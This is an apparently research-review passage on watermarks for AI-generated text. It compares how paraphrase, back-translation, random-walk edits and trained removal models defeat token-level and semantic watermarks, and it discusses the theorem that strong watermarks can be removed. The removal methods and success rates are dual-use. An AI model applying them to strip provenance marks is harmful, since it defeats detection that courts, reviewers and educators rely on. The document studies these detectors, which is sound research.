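Paraphrase weakened detection of SynthID-Text about as much as detection of the green list, and Unigram withstood it better than either, as the arithmetic above would suggest. The figures vary widely with the model and the task. After the same paraphrase, the green-list detector caught 86% of OPT's texts but only 33% of Llama's. SynthID-Text's detection rate before paraphrase was also unusually high here. In the test by Nemecek and colleagues described earlier, its detector caught only 39% of unmodified 200-token passages at the same false positive rate.

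*SAMark* (2026), which proposes a competing watermark, reports similar losses for SynthID-Text. Detection fell from at least 99% to between 23% and 53%, depending on the rewrite and the test set.

A general-purpose chatbot lowered detection more than Dipper did. Liang and colleagues took 100 correctly detected texts for each watermark and had ChatGPT paraphrase them once. Detection fell below 30% for every scheme, including Unigram. In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had assumed that anyone rewriting the text to remove a watermark would have a much weaker model than the one that wrote it, so the text would get worse. That assumption is much less safe now that capable models are cheap and widely available.

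Luan and colleagues tested their own green-list scheme and five others on 500 watermarked and 500 unwatermarked texts. They did not test Unigram or SynthID-Text. Replacing 30% of the eligible words with synonyms left most of the schemes usable. With enough tokens, their own scheme and two other green-list variants still had true positive rates above 85%. They also tested paraphrasing with an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a much newer one, GPT-5.6 Luna. After paraphrase by either model, none of the six watermarks was reliably detectable, and the true positive rate for their own scheme was below 10% at a nominal false positive rate of 1%.

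They also varied how many preceding tokens the hash used. After paraphrase by GPT-5.6 Luna, watermarked texts remained easiest to tell from unwatermarked ones when the hash used one token. They were harder to tell apart with two and almost indistinguishable with four, as the survival calculation predicts.

A detector that scores stretches of a text separately may recover some of the detection lost to rewriting. A single z-score ignores where the green tokens are, and rewriting is often uneven. Suppose that a rewriter leaves a 200-token stretch of a 1,000-token text untouched, with 130 of its tokens green, and reduces the share of green tokens in the other 800 to the level expected by chance. The z-score is 1.90 for the whole text but 4.24 for the untouched stretch. Searching many stretches creates more chances for a false positive, so the threshold must rise to keep the false positive rate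 the same.

In *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*, Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026) trained a classifier on such local patterns and on how much they changed under further paraphrasing. It achieved an AUC of 0.912 on 1,500-token green-list texts after eight rewrites. This seems to contradict Luan and colleagues, but the paraphrasers had only about seven billion parameters and the texts were long. A classifier with this AUC could also miss many texts at a 1% false positive rate.

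### A courtroom test with very short texts

Tamim and Khan (2026) report the most striking results in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, their study of whether watermark evidence would satisfy American courts. They tested the green list, Unigram and SynthID-Text watermarks as implemented in MarkLLM, an open-source toolkit. Paraphrasing with a small Qwen model made the watermark undetectable in 58 of 59 cases for SynthID-Text and in every case for the other two (100 and 41 cases).

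The 59 cases are repeated paraphrases of six original texts. The study had 30 watermarked texts per method and paraphrased each of them many times. Before any paraphrasing, the detectors had caught only nine of the green-list texts, five of the Unigram texts and six of the SynthID-Text ones, so they missed between 70% and 83%.

The high miss rate is unsurprising because the texts were only 50 tokens long. With half the vocabulary green, a 50-token text needs 40 green tokens to reach a z of 4. The models that wrote the texts were also fairly small, with 1.5 billion and 9 billion parameters.

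The study also counted a text as a loss when its result moved from "watermarked" to "uncertain", which the toolkit's SynthID-Text detector returns when a score is close to its threshold. The detector had already rated 24 of the 30 unmodified texts as uncertain. The study's percentages imply that 56 of the 58 losses were moves to "uncertain" and that only two texts were rated unwatermarked. An uncertain result may be as useless to a prosecutor as a negative one, but it does not show that the signal was gone.

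Tamim and Khan also discarded many paraphrases, keeping only those that met limits on similarity, length and amount of change. They report that 23% to 34% passed these filters, but the 450 attempts they describe per method would mean that between a third and a half were rejected. One filter excluded paraphrases that changed too little, which are the most likely to keep a watermark. Another required a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, but Frias's reversed medical instruction shows that a text can pass such a test with its meaning inverted.

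The study is good evidence that these configurations are unsuitable for very short texts. It gives little basis for estimating how often paraphrase defeats SynthID-Text on a full page, and Tamim and Khan caution that they did not test Google's production system. A court would be more worried that the SynthID-Text detector flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%) as watermarked.

### Why translation results conflict

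In WaterPark, translation into French and back weakened SynthID-Text more than paraphrase did. Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) appear to find the opposite in *Vaporizer*. They generated texts from 100 prompts, translated them into French, German or Spanish and back, and separately paraphrased them with two older models, BART and Pegasus. By their count, translation removed the SynthID-Text watermark from only 2% to 3% of texts, while paraphrasing with Pegasus removed it from 14%.

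The count uses a very strict definition of removal, and the average scores lead to a different conclusion. A Unigram watermark counted as removed only if z fell below 0, and a SynthID-Text watermark only if the average score fell below 0.5. Those cut-offs are close to the average for unwatermarked text, so a text could lose nearly all its signal and still count as a failure to remove the watermark.

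| Version of the text | Unigram, average z | Unigram, "removed" | SynthID-Text, average score | SynthID-Text, "removed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | 8.43 | – | 0.563 | – |
| Translated and back | 6.03 to 6.46 | 4% to 5% | 0.526 to 0.530 | 2% to 3% |
| Paraphrased by BART | 4.22 | 2% | 0.544 | 3% |
| Paraphrased by Pegasus | 0.93 | 23% | 0.538 | 14% |
| Unwatermarked | −0.52 | – | 0.501 | – |

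Translation did weaken the Unigram watermark less than paraphrase. The highest z after Pegasus was 3.54, so a detector with the usual threshold of 4 would have missed all of those texts, not just 23%. For SynthID-Text, the average score fell further after translation than after either paraphrase. Translation left between 40% and 47% of the excess over unwatermarked text, while Pegasus left about 60%. Pegasus had the higher removal count because its scores were more scattered, which put more of them below 0.5. Judged by average scores, *Vaporizer* and WaterPark agree about SynthID-Text.

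Other differences are real. A fairly literal translator may bring back "committee" and "vote" while changing the words around them, which would do more harm to a watermark that hashes neighbouring words than to one with a fixed list, such as Unigram. That could explain why Unigram kept 92% detection on Qwen's summaries. But on Llama's texts its detection fell to 34% after translation, compared with 63% after paraphrase, so the type of watermark cannot be the whole explanation.

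Liang and colleagues found that another watermark, whose detector is sensitive to text length, became much harder to detect when translation shortened the output. On OPT's texts, its detection rate was 96% after paraphrase and 15% after translation. On Qwen's summaries, it was 74% after paraphrase and 98% after translation. Whether translation or paraphrase weakens detection more therefore depends on the watermark, the models and the measure.

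Both teams translated the text back into English before testing it. Someone who wants a German article would keep the German translation, which is a more severe change for a token-level watermark because the translator chooses the German words without the watermark key. Only names, numbers and a few borrowed words carry over from the English. This is one reason researchers have tried to put the watermark in the meaning of whole sentences.

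## Watermarks carried by sentence meaning

A semantic watermark puts its hidden pattern in the meaning of whole sentences, which a faithful rewrite should preserve. The generator chooses between sentences with different meanings, and the detector checks whether the choices favour meanings selected by a secret key. Software has to measure meaning with a model, so the watermark's stability depends on how consistently that model measures a sentence and its paraphrases.

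### Dividing meaning into regions

*SemStamp* (2023) introduced an early version. It uses an encoder, a model that turns each sentence into an embedding, with extra training so that paraphrases of one sentence get similar embeddings. Random planes then cut the space of embeddings into regions, much as three cuts through the centre of an apple can divide it into eight pieces. The software writes one sentence at a time:

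1. The language model writes a candidate for the next sentence, and the encoder finds its region.
2. The key and the region of the previous sentence determine which regions are allowed.
3. If the candidate falls in an allowed region, at a safe distance from the nearest plane, the software keeps it. Otherwise the model tries again, up to a limit.

The detector counts the sentences in allowed regions and applies the same kind of z-test used for green lists. Suppose a text has 12 sentences and a quarter of the regions are allowed each time. About three sentences would fall in allowed regions by chance. If all 12 do, z = (12 − 3)/√(12 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 6. To keep the false positive rate below 1%, the detector must require at least eight of the 12, so it misses the watermark if a rewrite moves five sentences into forbidden regions.

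### Why a paraphrase usually stays in its region

Sentences with similar meanings have embeddings separated by a small angle. A random plane separates two embeddings at an angle of θ degrees with probability θ/180, so h planes leave them in the same region with probability (1 − θ/180)^h. If a sentence and its paraphrase have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the angle is about 26 degrees and three planes leave them in the same region 63% of the time, rising to 78% at a similarity of 0.97. SemStamp's safety distance raises these probabilities by rejecting sentences whose embeddings are so close to a plane that a small shift would move them across it.

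Random planes can still separate two similar sentences, so *k-SemStamp* (2024) clusters typical sentences from a given kind of text and uses the clusters as regions.

A paraphrase is more likely to fall outside the original sentence's region when it drops a detail, or when it merges or splits sentences. Someone might split the sentence about the committee into "Two members were ill. The committee therefore postponed the vote." Neither new sentence means quite what the original did, so either could fall in a different region.

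SemStamp shares a weakness with token-level watermarks that hash the preceding token. A sentence counts reliably only if both it and the previous sentence stay in their regions. If each has a 63% chance of staying, both stay only about 40% of the time. Reordering sentences does similar damage.

### Removing the dependence on order

*SAMark* uses the same regions throughout a text. The key determines two directions in embedding space, and each sentence leans towards or away from each of them, which gives four regions. The software picks one region at random for the whole response. For each sentence, it generates 64 candidates, discards those outside the region and favours those far from its edges. The detector adds up the leanings of all the sentences to infer the chosen region, then tests how consistently the sentences fall there.

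A human-written article on a single subject may also lean consistently in one direction because its sentences are similar. The threshold therefore has to be set by testing unwatermarked text, and one that suits one subject may not suit another.

The table shows the share of texts that each detector caught at a 1% false positive rate. Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, wrote the texts, and GPT-4.1-mini rewrote whole passages. In the stricter paraphrase, GPT-4.1-mini also avoided the original wording.

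| Material | Watermark | Unmodified | Paraphrased | Stricter paraphrase | To Chinese and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book summaries | Green list | 100% | 64.0% | 34.4% | 54.4% |
| Book summaries | SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 23.8% | 10.4% | 12.6% |
| Book summaries | SemStamp | 96.0% | 49.8% | 39.8% | 58.6% |
| Book summaries | SAMark | 98.0% | 90.5% | 88.1% | 87.1% |
| Web text | Green list | 100% | 77.7% | 29.0% | 64.2% |
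| Web text | SynthID-Text | 99.2% | 44.1% | 25.1% | 44.1% |
| Web text | SemStamp | 95.1% | 28.6% | 17.2% | 54.7% |
| Web text | SAMark | 94.5% | 78.6% | 76.8% | 84.2% |

SAMark lost far less than the others under the stricter paraphrase. After an ordinary paraphrase of web text, though, the green list did almost as well as SAMark, and SemStamp did much worse than either. Evidently, putting the watermark in the meaning is not enough by itself. Keeping sentences away from the edges of their region also matters a great deal. In a separate test on book summaries, removing SAMark's formula for favouring sentences far from the edges cut detection after the stricter paraphrase from 93% to 67%.

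A newer scheme simplifies the idea further. Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026), in *SemField*, use a key to draw one random direction, ω. Their detector adds the embeddings of all the sentences to get a total, A, and computes

Z = ω·A / ‖A‖

where ‖A‖ is the length of A. The generator chooses whichever of 64 candidates raises Z most. Since a sum is the same in any order, shuffling intact sentences has no effect at all. For a text written independently of the key, Z follows the standard normal distribution, so about 1% of such texts should score above 2.33. That calculation averages over random keys, however. With one fixed key, human texts on similar subjects would tend to score high or low together.

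Two versions of SemField caught between 88% and 90% of texts at a 1% false positive rate, averaged over unmodified text and four kinds of paraphrase. Among 12 other watermarks, including SAMark, the best on each model averaged between 78% and 82%. Including unmodified text raises all of these averages. If SemField caught every unmodified text, its average for the paraphrased ones would be 85% to 88%. The texts also came from very small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

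*Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026) tested another watermark based on meaning. The method steers a model's internal activations along a secret direction, in the hope that a paraphrase would carry the same trace. The paper concluded that this does not make a robust text watermark.

### Translation into German and French

In *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026) translated watermarked English texts into German and French and tested the translations without converting them back to English.

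The dual-embedding watermark biases individual tokens but uses meaning to set each bias. One model embeds the last few tokens, and a table gives an embedding for each candidate token. Secret random matrices generated from the key map both embeddings into a common space. The software then raises or lowers the candidate's score according to their cosine similarity. Words with similar meanings get similar biases, so a synonym should keep part of the signal. A German equivalent may also keep some of it, because the model that embeds the context is multilingual.

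The texts were 200 tokens long, and GPT-4o-mini paraphrased or translated them. The table gives detection rates at a threshold that flagged 1% of unwatermarked English texts. ATW, another semantic scheme, derives its bias from the meaning of the preceding text but does not give similar words similar biases.

| Watermark | Unmodified | Paraphrased | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-embedding, stronger setting | 99.9% | 54.3% | 52.1% | 29.9% |
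| Dual-embedding, weaker setting | 98.6% | 35.2% | 43.8% | 24.3% |
| ATW | 100% | 64.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| k-SemStamp | 81.9% | 24.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Green list | 99.9% | 19.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.9% | 42.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |

The high detection rate in German is hard to interpret because the false positive rate in German is unknown. Schäfer and colleagues set the threshold on English text and warn that it may not carry over. Their other figures suggest that it does not. At a threshold that flagged 5% of unwatermarked English texts, the detector caught 90.4% of the German translations under the stronger setting. If it had also flagged only 5% of unwatermarked German texts, the AUC would have to be at least 0.904 × 0.95, or 0.86. The team measured a German AUC of only 0.76 when comparing watermarked and unwatermarked texts under the same conditions, which means the threshold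 would flag at least 16% of unwatermarked German translations.

Some signal survives, but how much depends heavily on the model that writes the text. In the weaker setting, the detection rate in German was 44% with Llama-3.2-3B, 4% with Gemma-7B and 6% with Falcon-7B. Replacing the token embeddings of Gemma and Falcon with Llama's raised both to about 50%, although the English threshold makes those figures uncertain too.

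### Watermarks that a model adds on instruction

All the watermarks above need access to the software that generates the text. An in-context watermark needs only an instruction in the prompt, so someone other than the provider can use it. In 2026, the organisers of ICML, a machine-learning conference, used a related method to look for AI-written peer reviews and identified 795, about 1% of the total.

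*Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied three kinds of instruction, which ask a model to use more tokens from a given set, favour words that begin with certain letters, or write sentences whose initial letters spell out a secret string. These marks are in the wording, not the meaning, so by the earlier arithmetic they should be vulnerable to paraphrase.

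None of the 14 models tested followed all three instructions well. Gemini 3 Pro followed the one about initial letters perfectly, but its answers became stilted. The team therefore trained Qwen3-14B to follow the instructions. After training, its watermarks were almost always detectable in text that had not been rewritten. The table gives the AUC after various rewrites.

| Instruction | Unmodified | One paraphrase | Three paraphrases | To French and back | Summarised, then expanded |
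|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred tokens | 0.993 | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.932 | 0.757 |
| Initial letters of words | 0.999 | 0.897 | 0.872 | 0.977 | 0.887 |
| Initial letters of sentences | 0.999 | 0.873 | 0.796 | 0.979 | 0.597 |

Translating a text into French and back reduced detection of the secret string only a little. Summarising and expanding a text replaces its sentences, and detection was then only slightly better than guessing.

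These AUCs make detection look more reliable than it was at a 1% false positive rate. Liu and colleagues report that, at this rate, the detector caught at least 94% of each type of response before paraphrase. After a plain paraphrase by a language model, it caught 45% of the responses with preferred tokens, 63% of those with favoured initial letters and 61% of those with a secret string. Three paraphrases lowered the AUCs further, but the paper gives no detection rates for that case.

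Watermarks with similar AUCs can have very different detection rates at the same false positive rate. In *SAMark*'s tests on paraphrased web text, k-SemStamp had an AUC of 0.875 and detected 22.5% of texts at a 1% false positive rate. UPV, a token-level watermark, had an AUC of 0.879 and detected 75%.

### Computing cost and text quality

Resampling takes a lot of computation because the model discards most of what it writes. If a quarter of the regions were allowed and candidates were spread evenly across all regions, each sentence would take four attempts on average. In practice, SemStamp generated about 64 tokens for every token it kept and SAMark about 47, whereas a green list or SynthID-Text discards none.

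The dual-embedding scheme avoids resampling. It took 4.8 seconds to write a text, compared with 3.8 seconds without a watermark and 57 seconds with k-SemStamp. Even with 100 attempts per sentence, k-SemStamp found no acceptable candidate about 2% of the time.

Diffusion language models can refine many parts of a text at once, which may offer another way to reduce the overhead. *DenMark* (2026) proposes a semantic watermark for these models. It caught 80% of texts at a 1% false positive rate, while the strongest alternative caught 44%. Both figures are averages over 48 combinations of model, rewrite, and either watermark setting or material.

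Choosing every sentence from one region of meaning can also make a text repetitive. Without SAMark's repetition filters, 29% of four-word sequences in its book summaries were repeats, compared with 5% with the filters on. GPT-4.1-mini preferred SAMark's filtered web text to unwatermarked text in 82% of paired comparisons, but placed it slightly below unwatermarked text when ranking all the watermarks together. The dual-embedding watermark was easier to detect at its stronger setting, but a judge model preferred unwatermarked text more often at that setting than at the weaker one.

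### When there is only one thing to say

A semantic watermark influences what a text says, so it needs content that can vary. A story can continue in many ways, but the minutes of a committee meeting have to report that illness delayed a vote, and every accurate sentence about the delay has nearly the same embedding. If that embedding lies in a region the watermark forbids, the generator must either write something with a different meaning or leave the sentence unmarked.

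Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026), in *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs*, call this "region collapse". They sampled 100 good outputs for each of several tasks and compared them using SemStamp's encoder. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for translations and 0.92 for summaries, but only 0.59 for open-ended text. On unedited model translations of German passages of eight to ten sentences, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate was 30% for SemStamp, 11% for a green list and 1% for k-SemStamp.

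SeqMark, Le and colleagues' own scheme, samples likely outputs, subtracts the average of their embeddings from each one and divides the resulting differences into regions. It detected all of the translated passages. However, SeqMark deliberately puts similar sentences in different regions, so a paraphrase can easily move a sentence from one region to another. Le and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it more vulnerable to paraphrase than SemStamp. Their early tests don't settle this, because most of the paraphrases were poor.

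This conflict is hard to avoid because a watermark that withstands paraphrase has to treat sentences with the same meaning alike, but when the meaning is fixed, the model can choose only between such sentences. Short texts make detection harder still, since a one-sentence answer provides only one observation.

### How far this weakens the case against watermarks

These results are strong evidence against the claim that any paraphrase removes any watermark. In SAMark's tests, its detector still identified between 73% and 93% of paraphrased texts at a 1% false positive rate, across two models and two kinds of material. For long, open-ended text and an ordinary paraphraser, most rewrites with the same meaning kept the signal, contrary to what the general argument against detectors assumes.

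The evidence that these watermarks survive is weaker when someone knows how they work and wants to remove them. Neither *SAMark* nor the main paraphrase tests in *SemField* included such an adversary. Fixed regions, like Unigram's single green list, may also be easier for an outsider to learn than regions that change with the context. Schäfer and colleagues tested whether an outsider could forge their watermark from examples of its output. Only 2.5% of the forgeries passed at a 1% false positive rate, but the forgery method was not designed for their scheme, and they did not test a removal attack designed for it.

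Liu and colleagues tested a model trained to remove watermarks. It evaded detection on more than 97% of responses but often lost substantive points. When they counted only responses that kept nearly all the original content, its success rate fell to between 26% and 38%. A plain paraphrase did about as well or better, at 37% to 55%. For those watermarks, the need to keep the content intact substantially limited the trained model but did little to hinder ordinary paraphrasing.

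A robust watermark creates a different risk if its encoder misjudges meaning. Frias's reversed medical instruction had an embedding close to the original's, so a watermark that relies on a similar encoder might survive the reversal. The detector could then attribute the reversed advice to a provider whose model never gave it.

The main practical limit of semantic watermarks is that Gemini and Claude currently use token-level watermarks. Semantic watermarks have done well in tests with small models and long passages, but a provider that used resampling to add them would have to generate dozens of times as much text as it delivered.

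## The proof that strong watermarks can be removed, and the dispute over it

The tests described so far used particular watermarks and rewriting tools, so a better watermark might have done better. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that, under two assumptions, no watermark can resist every attempt to remove it. The dispute since then has mostly been about those assumptions.

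The theorem concerns strong watermarks. A watermark is strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without making the output much worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as edits to a small share of the words. The theorem doesn't rule out weak watermarks, and some have been proven to survive the changes specified for them.

### What the remover needs

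The proof measures the quality of a response y to a prompt x with a function Q(x, y), which ranges from 0 to 1. The remover starts with a watermarked response and succeeds by producing another that is at least as good and that the detector does not flag. The remover has no key and need not know which watermark the provider uses. The proof does assume two tools, which it calls oracles because it ignores how they work:

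- A quality oracle returns Q(x, y) for any response, so the remover can tell good output from bad.
- A perturbation oracle makes a small random change to a response. With at least some fixed probability, written ε_pert, the new version is no worse than the old one.

The remover makes one random change after another and discards any that push the quality below its starting level.

### A random walk among good answers

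Picture every good answer as a point, with a line between two points if a single small change turns one answer into the other. This is a graph, and the remover's accepted changes form a random walk on it. Suppose the prompt asks for one sentence about the committee's vote, and only four answers are good enough:

- A: The committee postponed the vote because two members were ill.
- B: The committee delayed the vote because two members were ill.
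- C: The committee postponed the vote because two members were sick.
- D: The committee delayed the vote because two members were sick.

At each step, the perturbation oracle picks one of the two places where the answers differ and chooses one of the two possible words there at random. The sentence stays the same half the time and changes to each of the two neighbouring answers a quarter of the time. The table shows where a walk starting at A is likely to be.

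| Steps | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 25% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 26.6% | 25% | 25% | 23.4% |
| 10 | 25.05% | 25% | 25% | 24.95% |

In a simple watermark for this example, a secret key selects one of the four answers at random, the model always gives that answer, and the detector flags only that answer. If someone without the key writes one of the four, the detector has a 25% chance of flagging it, which is its false positive rate. If the key selected A, the detector is certain to flag the text at the start, but after ten steps the chance is barely above 25%, so the remover's text is about as likely to be flagged as text written without the key.

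The perturbation oracle might also propose a bad word, such as "green" for "ill". The quality oracle would reject it, and the remover would try again. If a third of the proposals failed this way, ten steps would take about 15 attempts.

The general proof follows the same course:

1. If the walk can get from any good answer to any other, and does not return to its starting point only at fixed intervals, the probabilities of its position settle down to the same values wherever it started. The number of steps this takes is the mixing time.
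2. Those final probabilities depend on the prompt and the two oracles. The key played no part in any of them, so the end point reveals nothing about the key.
3. The detector's false positive rate, ε_pos, limits how often it flags a text that someone chose without the key. The end point is such a text.

In the basic version of the theorem, the remover succeeds with a probability of about (1 − ε_pos)/2, using a number of attempts at most proportional to the longest mixing time divided by ε_pert. If the false positive rate ε_pos is 10%, the chance of success is about 45%. The probability is halved because this version assumes that the walk mixes only among answers of at least median quality, so the guarantee covers only the better half of starting texts. If the walk also mixes when lower-quality answers are included, the chance of success approaches 1 − ε_pos. No remover without the key could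 expect more, since the detector may flag even an unmarked text.

The proof depends on a key drawn at random, so it does not cover style detectors, which have none.

### Whether a walk can reach every good answer

Some prompts have only one good answer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a set of equations whose solution must appear in a fixed format. The remover cannot vary such an answer, but they point out that the provider cannot watermark it either.

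*Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise with a theoretical limit. If a watermark leaves the overall probability of each text, P(y), unchanged and has a false positive rate of at most α, its detector must miss at least the sum of max(P(y) − α, 0) over all possible texts. For N equally likely answers, that is 1 − Nα, or zero if this is negative. The four-answer watermark above reaches the limit, with no misses at a false positive rate of 25%. At a false positive rate of 1%, any watermark on those four answers would miss at least 96% of the model's texts. The limit falls to zero at that rate only with 100 answers or more.

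So a useful watermark needs many good answers. The remover also needs to be able to move between them in small steps, which a large number of answers does not guarantee. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, the main reply to the theorem, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) imagine two good responses to a request for a story, *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings*. Changing one into the other through small edits would probably produce muddled mixtures that a strict quality check rejects, so the good answers may fall into separate groups that the remover cannot move between.

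The committee example could have an island too. "Illness delayed the vote" is another good answer, but changing a single word in any of the other four can't produce it. If the detector flagged all four, the walk would never reach an unflagged answer. A remover can cross such gaps by making larger changes or by tolerating a temporary drop in quality. But a tool that makes larger changes without spoiling the text has to be better at writing, and the theorem is most interesting when the remover's tools are much weaker than the watermarked model.

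### How fast real walks mix

Mixing can be fast even when there are many possible answers. The passage in the earlier example, with 20 places that each have two possible wordings, has over a million versions. If each step redraws the wording at one randomly chosen place, it takes about 72 steps on average to redraw every place at least once. Once every place has been redrawn, the wording no longer depends on the starting text.

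The usual bound on the mixing time grows with 1/(1 − g), where g is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of step probabilities. The value of g is 0.5 for the four answers and 0.95 for the 20-place passage. In real texts the choices depend on one another, which can push g much closer to 1. For example, changing the culprit in a detective story means changing clues throughout, and most of the half-changed versions make no sense.

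Nobody can calculate g for all good essays on a subject, so Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether altered texts still resembled their starting points. They took two responses to the same prompt, altered one repeatedly, and asked a language model which of the two the result came from. Guessing would be right half the time. Llama-3.1-70B gave the right answer in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and two other models settled the remaining 53. The walks lasted 100 to 1,000 steps, with fewer steps when each change was larger.

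This is strong evidence that the walks had not mixed, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they would remove a watermark. It is much weaker evidence that the watermark survived, because a model can recognise a story by its plot after most of the wording has changed, and a green-list watermark is in the wording. Some of the study's walks removed the watermark even though its tests found no sign of mixing, so full mixing is sufficient for removal but not necessary.

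### How well models judge quality

Zhang and colleagues defend the quality oracle by arguing that checking a text should be no harder than writing it. They also expect progress in AI to make watermarks easier to remove. They imagine a prompt with so many arbitrary conditions that only one good answer satisfies them all. A model that could find that answer would have no choices left in which to put a watermark. They note that the models of 2023 were far from able to do this.

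The automatic judges that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested were unreliable. Human annotators made 795 judgments of whether altered texts had preserved the quality of the originals. The best automatic judge, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned for the task, achieved an F1 of 77.4%. It was too expensive to run at every step of a long walk, so the removal experiments used a smaller model with an F1 of 69.8%. When that model rated quality as preserved, the annotators disagreed about a third of the time.

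These judges date from 2024, and the study acknowledges that better ones could make removal practical. The figures therefore don't establish a lasting limit on automatic judgment.

### How often removal worked

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 200-token news texts written by Llama-2-7B with three watermarks. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green list and from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram. A detector with a threshold of 4 would miss most of the altered texts. The team used a looser threshold of 1.645, which flags about 5% of unmarked texts. The green-list average was just below that threshold, so the detector would probably still catch many of the green-list texts.

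GPT-4 compared the altered texts with the originals. It strongly preferred the original more often than it strongly preferred the altered version, by 7 to 9 percentage points depending on the watermark. That suggests the changes did little damage, but the score did not count slight preferences and covered only texts whose watermark had been removed.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* reported much less success at removing watermarks. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the texts with one of three watermarks, a green list, SIR or Adaptive. The last two take account of the meaning of the preceding text. The team altered the texts in seven ways, from replacing single words to paraphrasing whole documents. A removal counted as successful if the final detection score fell below a threshold that about 2.3% of unmarked texts should exceed. On average, 26.1% of attempts succeeded. Ten volunteers then reviewed up to 20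 successes for each combination of watermark and method, and judged 59.5% of them worse than the original. Counting only removals that preserved quality, the average success rate was 10.5%.

| Watermark | Average removal rate | Average after human review | Most effective method after human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 24% | 10% | 23% |
| SIR | 44% | 17% | 49% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 4% | 18% |

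The averages give ineffective methods as much weight as effective ones. Someone trying to remove a watermark would presumably choose an effective method, so the last column is a better guide to the risk. But it is based on few human judgments. The 49% for SIR depends on a review of 20 texts, and the volunteers accepted 13 of them.

Removing the watermark was sometimes a bigger obstacle than preserving quality. When the team replaced short stretches of green-list text, much as Zhang and colleagues had done, the volunteers accepted 14 of the 20 successes they reviewed, but only 32% of attempts had removed the watermark. Without access to the detector, a remover also can't tell when to stop. Across all methods, 36.4% of walks reached a low enough score at some point, but only 26.1% had one at the end.

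None of this refutes the theorem, because Harel-Canada and colleagues dispute only whether its conditions hold in practice. They accept that a walk might reach its final probabilities given unlimited steps. If good answers do form islands, even unlimited steps may not be enough, and the theorem does not apply to the tools in question. *Disappearing Ink*, by a different group (also Zhang and colleagues), proves a separate theorem for program code, which the next section covers.

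### Equal quality is not the same meaning

The theorem allows the remover to change what the text means, and Zhang and colleagues stress that their method does not preserve meaning. A student who needs an essay, for example, can use any essay that would get the same grade. The proof does not automatically apply to someone who wants to keep the meaning, because that requirement is stricter.

In the proof, quality depends only on the prompt and the response, so the key doesn't affect which answers the walk may visit. If the walk may visit only texts that mean the same as the watermarked one, the permitted set depends on that text, and therefore on the key the model used to write it. This makes little difference for a green list, because the key mainly affects word choice. But a semantic watermark uses the key to choose the meaning, so all the faithful paraphrases might lie in regions that the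 key allows. The detector would then flag the text wherever the walk ended.

The difference disappears when the prompt fixes the meaning, as in a translation request. Every good answer then means the same thing, so the original proof applies again. Such texts also leave little variation in meaning for a semantic watermark to use, as Le and colleagues found with translations.

### Whether removal is possible, cheap or harmless

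The evidence on how hard it is to remove a watermark, and how much removal damages the output, comes from experiments. The theorem does not show that removal is easy or harmless, though people often cite it as if it did.

Removal is certainly possible for anyone who can write an equally good text without the watermarked model. Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025) concede this in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, which constructs a robust watermark. For someone with weaker tools, removal depends on whether the theorem's conditions hold, and nobody has verified them for a realistic collection of answers.

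The time needed to remove a watermark depends on the method and the watermark. The theorem limits the number of steps only in terms of the mixing time, which could be enormous. One document-level method in *Sandcastles in the Storm* took 213 seconds per step, so a walk of 100 steps would take almost six hours. Ordinary paraphrase is much faster and doesn't rely on a random walk. In tests by Luan and colleagues, it made all six token-level watermarks unreliable, though semantic watermarks such as SAMark usually survived it.

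Whether removing a watermark preserves the text's quality depends on who judges it and what the text is for. GPT-4's ratings showed little damage in one study, while human readers in the other rejected most of the successful removals. The removal model that Liu and colleagues trained often dropped substantive points. A student might accept that in an essay, but a company could not accept a contract with a condition missing.

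### What error-correcting codes guarantee

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a reader can recover it after some symbols have changed. Christ and Gunn applied the idea to watermarks in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). Their codewords are strings of bits that look random to anyone without the key. The generator uses a codeword to bias its choice of tokens, and the detector checks whether the bits it reads from the text are close to a codeword. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) adds that such codes are formally necessary for any watermark that is both robust and undetectable without the key.

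The original construction hides a large number of parity checks. Each is a small group of positions at which the bits of a codeword should add up to an even number. About half the checks hold by chance in unrelated text, and many more hold in watermarked text. If an editor flips each bit of a perfect codeword with probability p, a check on three positions still holds with probability (1 + (1 − 2p)³)/2. This is 76% when p is 10%, 56% when p is 25%, and 50% (the chance level) when p is 50%. With thousands of checks, a detector can easily distinguish 56% from 50%.

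Inserting or deleting a word is much more disruptive than replacing one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* that a single insertion can shift everything after it, so the checks are applied to the wrong bits. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, first proved that an undetectable watermark can survive a constant share of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even if an adversary chooses them. Their proof needs a large alphabet of symbols, and therefore much more freedom in the choice of each word than ordinary text offers.

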